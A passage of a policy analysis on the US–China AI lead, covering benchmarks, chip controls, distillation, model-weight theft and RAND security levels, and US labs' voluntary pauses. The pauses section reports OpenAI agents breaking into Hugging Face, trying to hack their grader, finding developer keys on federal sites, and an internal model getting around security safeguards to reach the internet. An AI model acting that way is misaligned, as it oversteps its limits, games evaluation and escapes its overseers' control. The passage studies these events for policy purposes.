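| Test | GLM 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing software bugs (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

Zhipu had said that GLM 5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6. Tuning may not explain the whole drop, because PortBench is also harder than the other tests. The mathematics test is now too easy to distinguish between these models.

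A gap stated as a percentage can mislead because it tends to shrink as the leading models approach full marks, even if the distance in months stays the same. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, while CAISI measured a gap of eight months that spring. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and by October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%.

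Comparing release dates also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, pointed out that Kimi K2.6 slightly beat Opus 4.6 on one index only about two months after Opus came out. But Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February, and the author thought this alone made the true gap about six months.

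A lab can also raise a model's score by letting it work longer on each answer (using more test-time compute). K3 came second on a private test of office work, but it took almost an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. It wrote 120,000 tokens (short chunks of text) per task, compared with 42,000 for K2.6. Moonshot's slow service accounts for some of the hour, but a country short of chips still can't run many copies of a model that needs this much computing for each task.

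### How much of the lead is due to chips

Moonshot stopped taking new K3 subscribers within days of the model's release because it didn't have enough compute to serve them. Semafor reported that Moonshot had pieced together capacity from several cloud providers to develop K3 and was looking for more advanced Nvidia chips for its next model.

Some of K3's compute may have come from chips that the controls are meant to keep out of China. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at two Chinese companies. Neither company had enough chips, so Moonshot had to link servers in different data centres. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a contract for 32 servers containing banned chips, though Moonshot disputes the documents. If the reports are right, K3 shows what a Chinese lab can do with smuggled American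 chips, but is much weaker evidence of what it could do without them.

In November, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all its overseas compute. The same month, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the US government announced its rule on remote access, according to *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* in The Information.

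The effect of a longer interval between Kimi releases on the American lead depends on how much each release improves. If each new model still got as close to the frontier as before but stayed in use longer, its average age would rise from three months to six, adding three months to Moonshot's average lag. If each release improved on the last by only as much as before, Moonshot would advance at half its old speed and fall another six months behind every year. The American lead would grow by less than either figure if a company with more chips, such as ByteDance or Alibaba, took Moonshot's place.

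Ambitious developers always want more chips, so wanting more doesn't prove that the controls are to blame. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said his hedge fund had always tried to get as much compute as possible, and it went from 100 chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019, well before the controls (CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*).

A rough calculation suggests that chips matter a lot but Chinese labs make up for most of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a lab with an eleventh of the compute would need 21 months to match GPT-5 (log 11 ÷ log 4 = 1.7 years). K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2, against GPT-5's 150.0.

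So Moonshot found a way to save about 15 months, perhaps by inventing better methods, copying American models, or tuning K2.5 to the tests. The estimate for GPT-5's compute could also be badly wrong, since Epoch labels it speculative. Mowshowitz's impression of K3 is consistent with copying. He thought Moonshot was further behind in pre-training (the long first stage, which uses huge amounts of text and compute) than in the later stages, where copying helps most.

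### How distillation works

Distillation, in general terms, takes four steps.

1. The copying lab collects questions and tasks in an area where it wants its model to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers. If the stronger model's owner has banned the lab, it may go through resellers or accounts in other names.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
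4. It trains its own model to produce answers like the ones it kept. It may also have the stronger model grade its own model's work.

Through distillation, the lab gets many worked examples of good answers without paying for the experiments it took to train the stronger model to produce them. Much of the computing also happens in the American company's data centres, so the lab is partly renting American chips.

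But the lab doesn't get the stronger model's weights or training software. It usually doesn't get the full reasoning behind an answer either, because American companies tend to hide or summarise it. It also doesn't learn about anything it didn't think to ask about.

A lab that distills another model also needs a capable model of its own to train, and building one takes most of the compute. Suppose the lab collects 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens in total. Pre-training a large model takes more than 10 trillion tokens, over 300 times as many. After distilling, the lab still needs chips to train the model further by trial and error and to serve its users.

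A distilled model can sometimes beat the model it learned from. Zhipu's GLM 5.1, which some people believe is partly a copy of Opus 4.6, outperformed it on a private test of ten hacking scenarios run by the security blog Dualuse. Ten scenarios are too few to settle much, but the result is plausible, because once a model is good enough to attempt a task, a lab can keep improving it by rewarding successful attempts, without further distillation from the stronger model.

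### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

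OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a House committee. It said that people at DeepSeek had written code to collect the outputs of American models and had gone through third parties to hide where the requests came from. The memo did not describe the volume of these requests.

After K3 came out, Anthropic and US officials accused Moonshot again, and Moonshot denied the accusations, according to Egypt Independent. China's commerce ministry called such accusations baseless and an excuse for sanctions. The ministry argued, in a statement translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be explained by copying, and that some are already the best in the world.

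The ministry's point about timing is weaker than it sounds, because a Chinese lab can pre-train a model on its own and add distilled answers near the end, which may take only weeks. It can also distil the previous American model while building a rival to the current one. The ministry is right that little evidence is public, since only the American companies can see their own logs. Those companies also gain if Washington punishes their competitors.

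Anthropic's counts, even if accurate, measure how much the Chinese companies collected, not how much it helped them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seem too few to explain how strong its models are. Moonshot's 3.4 million could have helped a good deal if the company chose its questions well.

The US response began in April. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) lists a White House memorandum against distillation, bills in both houses of Congress, and an arrangement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to coordinate their defences. The paper objects that distillation is a widely accepted technique. It is accepted when companies distil their own models, or other people's with permission, but Anthropic is complaining about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

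Blocking distillation completely would be hard, because a question from a lab trying to copy a model can look just like one from an ordinary customer. Companies can still make distillation slower and more expensive by checking who their customers are and refusing requests that come in suspicious patterns.

### Research, open weights and people

Chinese labs would learn from American ones even if distillation stopped, because sometimes they only need to know that an idea works. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how to build such a model. R1 scores 139 on Epoch's index, and o1-mini, one of OpenAI's September models, scores 137.

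Open weights now mostly help labs copy Chinese models, since the best open models are Chinese. They still affect the American lead, because any Chinese company can start from the strongest open Chinese model instead of its own. When a lab distills Claude and publishes the resulting weights, other companies also get what its model learned from Claude.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI, and Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance. Researchers like them may know which expensive experiments failed, something neither distillation nor published papers would reveal. Nobody has a good estimate of how many months this knowledge saves a lab. Chip controls don't stop it from spreading, though a lab still needs chips to use it.

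### A fixed delay, unless the leader stops

Copying seems to limit the US lead to a fairly steady delay without removing it, because a lab can't distil a model it can't yet access. Suppose an American company releases a model *r* months after finishing it, a Chinese lab needs another *c* months to copy it, and China would be *s* months behind without copying. The lead is then the smaller of *s* and *r* + *c*.

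In an invented example, *s* is 20 months, *r* is 1 and *c* is 5, so the lead is six months. If chip controls raised *s* to 32 and copying took no compute, the lead would still be six months, because China would catch up by copying. But copying does take compute. If the chip shortage also doubles *c* to 10, the lead grows to 11 months. That five-month gain is 42% of the 12 months added to *s*, close to the half assumed in the illustrative sum.

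The delay lasts only while American companies keep advancing. If they paused for six months in this example, Chinese labs would catch up and have nothing left to copy.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-month lag equals 7 points. If AI progress doubled in speed, the same lag would equal 14 points, more than the 8 that separated GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz makes this point about K3, writing that the gap is fewer months than before "but the months are denser now."

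Copying is also uneven, which may be good for safety. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at cyberattacks. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with such attacks, so a lab that distils them would collect few good examples. If that is the reason, the lead lasts longest in some of the most dangerous skills. But K3 broke into an entire simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its own safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

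American companies could lengthen the lead by keeping their best models internal. If they waited seven months before release instead of one, the lead in the first example would rise from six months to twelve. It could grow further if they used the unreleased models to speed up their own research, while Chinese labs could learn only from the older, public ones. A rival that wanted the newest model would have to steal its weights.

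Keeping models internal would harm safety in some ways, as well as reduce revenue. Outside researchers couldn't study the most capable systems, and neither the US nor the Chinese government could easily tell how large the lead was. Public tests of released models would show the two countries close together even if the real gap had doubled.

### Observations that should move the estimate

The release date of Moonshot's next major model will help show how much of the US lead depends on chips. At its old pace, Moonshot should release the model in early 2027. If it comes out in the second half of that year, and Moonshot has lost its overseas compute, chips probably explain much of the lead. If it comes out on time and does well on private tests, either Moonshot found other chips or the controls matter less than their supporters think.

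A Chinese model that matched the best American models after training only on Chinese chips would be stronger evidence against the controls. That evidence should count for less if the model needs several times more computing per task than American models, because the chip shortage would still limit how widely China could use it.

The crackdown on distillation also tests how much Chinese models depend on copying American ones. If American companies shut out most of the suspicious accounts and Chinese models are still about six months behind two releases later, copying was probably never very important, and more of the lead should survive than it seems. If the gap grows to a year instead, copying was a major reason it had stayed small, and defending against distillation could add as much time to the lead as tighter chip rules.

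New CAISI results on PortBench and other private tests deserve more weight than any public ranking. If a Chinese model matches a three-month-old American model on those tests, the US lead is less than half a year. If Chinese models keep scoring near the top on public tests but about half as well as American models on private ones, the lead is probably more than half a year.

Disclosures by US companies could change the estimate of the US lead more than any test. If a company revealed that it had used a much stronger model internally for six months before release, outsiders should add about six months to the lead they measure, unless Chinese labs were holding models back for as long.

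## Whether stolen model weights would erase a lead

Unlike distillation, stealing a model's weights gives a rival the finished model at once, even if the rival lacks the chips to train a comparable one.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, argues that weights deserve special protection because they combine everything that went into training: the chips, the data and the researchers' improvements to the methods. To use stolen weights, a thief would need only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is harder to keep secret and might be clear from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would let a thief generate more than 15 trillion tokens with a stolen copy.

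*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a theft could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage and make a race worse. The American lead is now closer to six months, so a theft today would probably erase less than the agenda warns of. But thieves could also take models that American companies haven't released, which may be several months further ahead.

### RAND's five security levels

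RAND interviewed about 30 specialists, including government security staff and people at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers a system at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
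| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The specialists disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

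*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes the attack that SL5 has to withstand as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. That budget is far less than the $25 billion or more that Scott Alexander thought training an upcoming American model might cost. Theft is even more attractive to a country that can't buy enough chips for such a training run at any price, so the chip controls probably give China more reason to steal.

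### Where the leading labs stand

In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a security researcher points out that no lab publicly states which security level it has reached, and says that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops. Outsiders have to infer the rest from company policies.

Anthropic's current security standard, ASL-3, is meant to protect against theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It also covers state-sponsored programmes, but only those using broad, untargeted techniques, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). This level of protection is roughly SL3. The paper criticises Anthropic for not setting a measurable threshold for how well its protections must work.

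Anthropic used to expect to need protection against states once AI dramatically accelerated AI research. In February 2026, it stopped promising to reach the highest levels of protection on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that all frontier developers reach roughly SL4 once AI can automate AI research, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to doing so alone.

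One trigger for that recommendation is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research. METR's October estimate suggests Anthropic is already close to this point. SL4 may also be too low. If a government came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power, it would make stealing the best model a top priority, and RAND designed SL5 for that kind of attack.

In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. But it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, months before that deadline. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had not focused on the physical security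 to match.

Other companies' commitments vary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on weight security in 11 companies' policies, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public security commitments. OpenAI's framework includes encrypted weights, approval by more than one person and compliance with common commercial security standards, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. These precautions are sensible, but meeting a commercial standard doesn't show that a company could stop a foreign intelligence service.

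*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* was written before Anthropic changed its policy. It found that Google DeepMind planned for at most SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. It concluded that no company was on track to stop state attackers by the time AI greatly accelerated research. Nothing in the 2026 policies clearly contradicts this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay, is harsher about Anthropic, arguing that three months of security blunders showed that its baseline security was low.

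The leading labs are therefore probably near SL3, with some measures from higher levels. A determined Chinese effort to steal their weights would have a good chance of success. Amodei seems to have thought so too. In his ChinaTalk interview, Schneider reminded him that he had once said a state would get the weights if stealing them was its top priority.

### What spies have taken so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing leaks of models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases the weights ended up online, which is different from a government secretly taking them for its own use.

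Spies and hackers have taken other things from companies that build AI. In 2024, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software while he was involved with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. RAND's examples include Operation Aurora, an attack that compromised trade secrets at Google and other American firms, and a criminal group's theft of Microsoft source code. Hackers have also broken into Microsoft's email.

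Stolen documents and chip designs are less useful than weights to a country under chip controls. The country would need an advanced factory to make chips from a design, and it would need chips to use a training method. But documents and designs are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that research ideas are spread across code, messages and people's heads, and that someone can pass on some of them in a brief conversation. Weights are a very large file that a company can keep in a few places and monitor.

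Unauthorised use of a model differs from theft of its weights because the company can cut off a user's access, but not the use of a stolen copy. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights.

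The lack of a confirmed theft isn't very reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know of never become public. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

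There is some better evidence that Chinese AI companies don't have the best American weights. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accused six of them of distilling American models, which a company that already had the weights would have little reason to do. However, a Chinese intelligence agency could have stolen a model without sharing it with these companies.

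### What a thief can do with a tenth of the compute

Suppose an American developer has enough compute to run a million copies of its best model, and a Chinese developer with a tenth as much compute steals the weights. The Chinese developer could run 100,000 copies if the model ran as efficiently on its hardware. The model would probably run less efficiently there, because the American developer built it for different machines. At 70% of the efficiency, the Chinese developer could run 70,000 copies.

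Whether that is enough depends on what the thief wants to do. It is more than enough to look for flaws in a rival's software or help design a weapon, and the thief can do either without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. It is more limiting for a country that wants to use the model throughout its economy and armed forces.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that running a stolen model wouldn't be very difficult, but that using it to develop the next one would be "substantially more difficult", partly because the stolen model is set up for another company's cluster. The thief would also have less compute, so a training run that takes the American developer three months would take the thief two and a half years, unless the thief found better methods or settled for a smaller run.

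The thief therefore starts falling behind as soon as the theft is over. Cotra assumes that research speed is proportional to the square root of labour × compute. On that assumption, if both developers have equally good human researchers, a thief with a tenth of the American developer's compute works roughly 1/√10, or 32%, as fast. In the year after the theft, it makes about as much progress as the American developer makes in 3.8 months, so it ends the year about 8.2 months behind.

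**Months behind one year after a single theft (illustrative)**

| American compute advantage | People do the research | AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| Tenfold | 8.2 | 10.8 |

The middle row uses Parrack's estimate of the gap between a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart. It may be the most realistic if one Chinese company receives the stolen model and has to use its own chips. The table assumes that the thief gets no further help from American models, but distilling later releases would keep the thief closer to the American lab.

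A thief that stays inside the victim's network would also do better. RAND thinks that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. If the thief took a new model every six months, it would be at most 5.4 months behind, and 2.7 months behind on average, even with a tenfold compute gap and AI doing the research. With a twofold gap, the average would be 1.5 months, so the larger gap would add little more than a month to the lead.

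### Before and after AI can automate research

Until AI can do AI research by itself, a stolen model is mainly a product. The thieves can sell it, use it for hacking or give it to their engineers as a tool, but they still have to do much of the work of building a better model, and the stolen one gradually goes out of date.

After that point, the stolen model can do the work of a research staff. Suppose the Chinese developer that stole it had 500 researchers and used half of its compute for experiments. It now uses the other half to run 50,000 copies of the model, each as good as one researcher. With 100 times as much labour and the same compute for experiments, it finds better methods ten times as fast as before (√100).

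If the American developer divides its compute in the same way, it has 500,000 copies and ten times as much compute for experiments, and is still ten times as fast as the thief. The United States therefore regains its lead quickly, but China has begun its own recursive self-improvement, probably with little time to check whether its models are safe. Someone who cares mainly about which country is ahead might find this tolerable, but it adds a second place where people could lose control of AI.

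The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses on labs that are close to fully automating AI research. By then, much of a model's value comes from the research it does inside the company, and rival governments have strong reasons to steal the model or stop the company from using it.

Chip controls still have an effect at this stage. If they halved the Chinese developer's compute, it could run only 25,000 copies and do half as many experiments, so its research would be five times as fast as before the theft instead of ten times. That is a big difference, but the theft would still be dangerous.

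### Whether theft makes the controls useless or essential

Chip controls might not protect an American lead if model weights are poorly secured. If China could steal each new model soon after an American company finished it, China would get the results of the training without needing the chips to do it.

Doubts about whether the labs can keep out Chinese spies are arguably a reason to support chip controls more strongly, not less. Encryption, background checks and guards can't protect a model that has already been stolen, but a shortage of chips still limits how many copies the thief can run and how quickly it can improve them. Amodei made a related point to ChinaTalk when he said that a country with enough chips "can make model after model".

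Which conclusion is right depends mostly on how many copies it takes to do serious harm. If a few hundred copies could help someone make a biological weapon, or if one badly controlled copy could escape, even a hundredfold compute gap offers little protection. If the main danger is a race to build much better AI, or an army that relies on millions of copies, the gap matters a great deal. It also matters more if weights are stolen once than if they are stolen regularly.

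Theft probably weakens the case for using the controls to buy time for safety, but doesn't destroy it. In the earlier distillation example, about 42% of the added lead survived copying. If there is also a 50% chance of a theft during the critical period, and a theft would erase half of the remaining added lead, then about 32% survives on average. With the other inputs to the illustrative sum unchanged, the gain falls from 0.9 months to 0.57, or about 17 days.

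If better security could prevent most thefts, it would raise the gain for less money than tighter chip rules would. It would also still work if China eventually made enough of its own chips. So a government that spends heavily on enforcing chip controls while leaving the labs near SL3 has its priorities wrong, even though the controls would limit the damage from a theft.

### A slowdown gives thieves more time

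If American companies slow down, thieves have more time to steal the companies' best model. If the chance of theft were 3% each month, it would be about one in six over a six-month pause.

A theft also does more harm during a pause, because the victim isn't advancing. Suppose a thief takes the model on the first day of a six-month pause and keeps developing it, with people doing the research. With a tenth of the American company's compute, the thief would end the pause ahead by about as much progress as the company normally makes in 1.9 months. With half the compute, it would be 4.2 months ahead. If theft is a real possibility, chip controls are therefore more valuable to a country that plans to slow down than to one that plans to keep racing.

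An American company could use part of the pause to improve its security, which might lower the monthly risk of theft enough to outweigh the extra months. Doing that work first would be safer still. Anthropic's policy also suggests that developers bound by a credible safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. This seems optimistic for rival countries, since a government that planned to break an agreement would find a stolen model very useful.

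### Observations that should change the estimate

Anthropic's July 2027 deadline for security improvements will be an early test. If the company meets it, and outside testers simulating well-resourced attackers fail to reach the weights, more of the American lead should survive a theft attempt, which would strengthen the case for the controls. If the improvements are late and AI is doing most of the company's research by then, a theft would probably erase more of the lead than estimated above. Results from OpenAI and Google would matter just as much, because a thief needs only one frontier model.

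Another good sign would be companies moving their most capable models into specially built sites. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that such sites, used for running finished models, can be built now with proven technology. They would have limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. These limits rule out much ordinary research and customer service, so a company that accepted them would show that it puts security ahead of convenience.

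If a theft of frontier weights became public, how the company discovered it would help show whether thieves could steal later models too. Detection within days by the company's own monitoring would suggest that they can't easily do it again. If the company found out only because a Chinese model behaved like one of its own unreleased models, thieves might have had access to its systems for years, and estimates of the lead should fall sharply.

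The year after a theft of model weights would test the argument that chip controls still work once the thief has them. The argument would gain support if the thief could serve only a small number of users and soon fell behind. If the thief kept up for a year, either it was still stealing or compute limits progress less than supporters of the controls believe.

A less obvious sign of theft would be Chinese labs losing interest in distillation while their models kept improving. That could mean they had obtained the weights, though they might instead have found better methods.

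## Whether US companies and government would use a lead to slow down

Even a lead that survives copying and theft makes nobody safer unless US companies or the government use some of it to slow down. By December 2026 there was some evidence about whether they would. OpenAI had paused training twice, Anthropic had put off training its next model, and the heads of both companies had asked for limits on the whole industry. The delays are the best guide to what companies will do, because a delay costs money from the first day, while asking for limits costs little and a commitment costs nothing until it falls due.

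### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. The attack was unrelated to the agents' task. Amodei wrote in his September essay that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them. They did little damage, but OpenAI had failed to contain its own models.

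OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (the later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company also took these steps because an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to count as "Critical" under its safety policy. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

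The new safeguards use compute for as long as they are in place. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much compute as running them. If the monitored work uses more than a fifth of the company's compute, monitoring takes over 4% of the total, which is more than the company would lose in a year from a two-week pause.

The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of the most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. News of the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data,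 and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) adds that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI therefore does stop after an accident with its models, at least for a week or two, but it is less clear that it would stop before one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

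### What Anthropic has promised and done

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

Less than a month later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

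The one commitment in the September essay that didn't depend on anyone else was to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access Anthropic's employees have. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help judge its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators alone don't slow development, but without them outsiders can't tell whether a company has slowed down as it claims.

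By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei announced several more steps in a second essay:

- When Anthropic finishes training a model that pushes the frontier forward, it will wait 14 days before letting that model help with research on more capable successors. Safety and security researchers don't have to wait.
- The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It may wait longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.
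- It paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports.
- It is moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Dozens had already moved, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

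Parekh (2026) says in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that the pause in releases will last until Anthropic's misuse detectors improve.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay. If so, the delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses of how a company might use a lead, because nothing forced Anthropic to wait. But outsiders have to take this on trust. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a user called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The question is fair, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 that same month. Another user, Jacob Young, replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that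 someone would blow the whistle. The embedded evaluators could settle the question by reporting what Anthropic's clusters were running in December.

### How much of the lead the delays use

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table compares the delays with leads of 6 and 12 months.

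| Delay | Length | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 8% | 4% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 6% | 3% |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least 42 days | 23% | 12% |

Anthropic's six-week delay is close to a quarter of a six-month lead, but the percentages overstate how much of the American lead anyone has given up. The three delays came at different times, so while one company held back, its American rivals could carry on. Anthropic mostly gave up some of its lead over OpenAI and Google, and if that lead was three months, the delay used up half of it.

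Companies also keep working during a delay. OpenAI kept running smaller training experiments in August, and when pretraining is delayed, Anthropic's researchers can still use the models they already have to look for better methods.

The 14-day wait is even less of a sacrifice than it seems. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a critic who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, supposes that it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a model nobody can control. At 14 days each, the waits add up to 84 days of extra life, which he considers pitiful.

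Even that is generous, as he realises, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In fact Anthropic can go on using its previous model. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *w* days, the company does work that the new model would have let it do in *w*/*s* days, so it loses only

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

A 14-day wait delays research by about 2.3 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and by seven days if it makes research twice as fast. Six such waits add up to a delay of two weeks in the first case and six weeks in the second. The wait may still be worthwhile, because it gives Anthropic time to find a dangerous fault in a model before that model helps to build its successor.

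These delays also have to be weighed against Anthropic's faster pace of work. The company told investors in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra thinks it already has. A company that works twice as fast as before but stops completely for six weeks still does in a year what used to take it 92 weeks.

The illustrative calculation assumed that Americans would use a quarter of the surviving lead for safety. That share now looks too high for what companies will do voluntarily, and a tenth seems closer. With the other inputs unchanged, using a tenth would cut the gain from the controls from 0.9 months to 0.36, or about 11 days.

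### Why companies won't go much further alone

Amodei says that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks the benefits are great and that careful developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, explained why someone with these beliefs wouldn't stop alone. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if one of its rivals does. Anthropic would then lower the odds of a good outcome for everyone by stopping alone.

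This could change if one company's decision to stop might persuade the others to stop too. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would rise to 95% (an invented figure) if every developer stopped. If *x* is the chance that the rest follow, stopping gives a 95*x* + 60(1 − *x*) percent chance of a good outcome, where 60% is the chance if none follow. That is higher than the 80% chance from continuing only when *x* is above 57%, and few people would put it that high. But the argument depends heavily on Anthropic being much safer than its rivals, and each developer is tempted to think this about itself.

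Häggström rejects this kind of calculation. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander has written against SURA, while Mowshowitz and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

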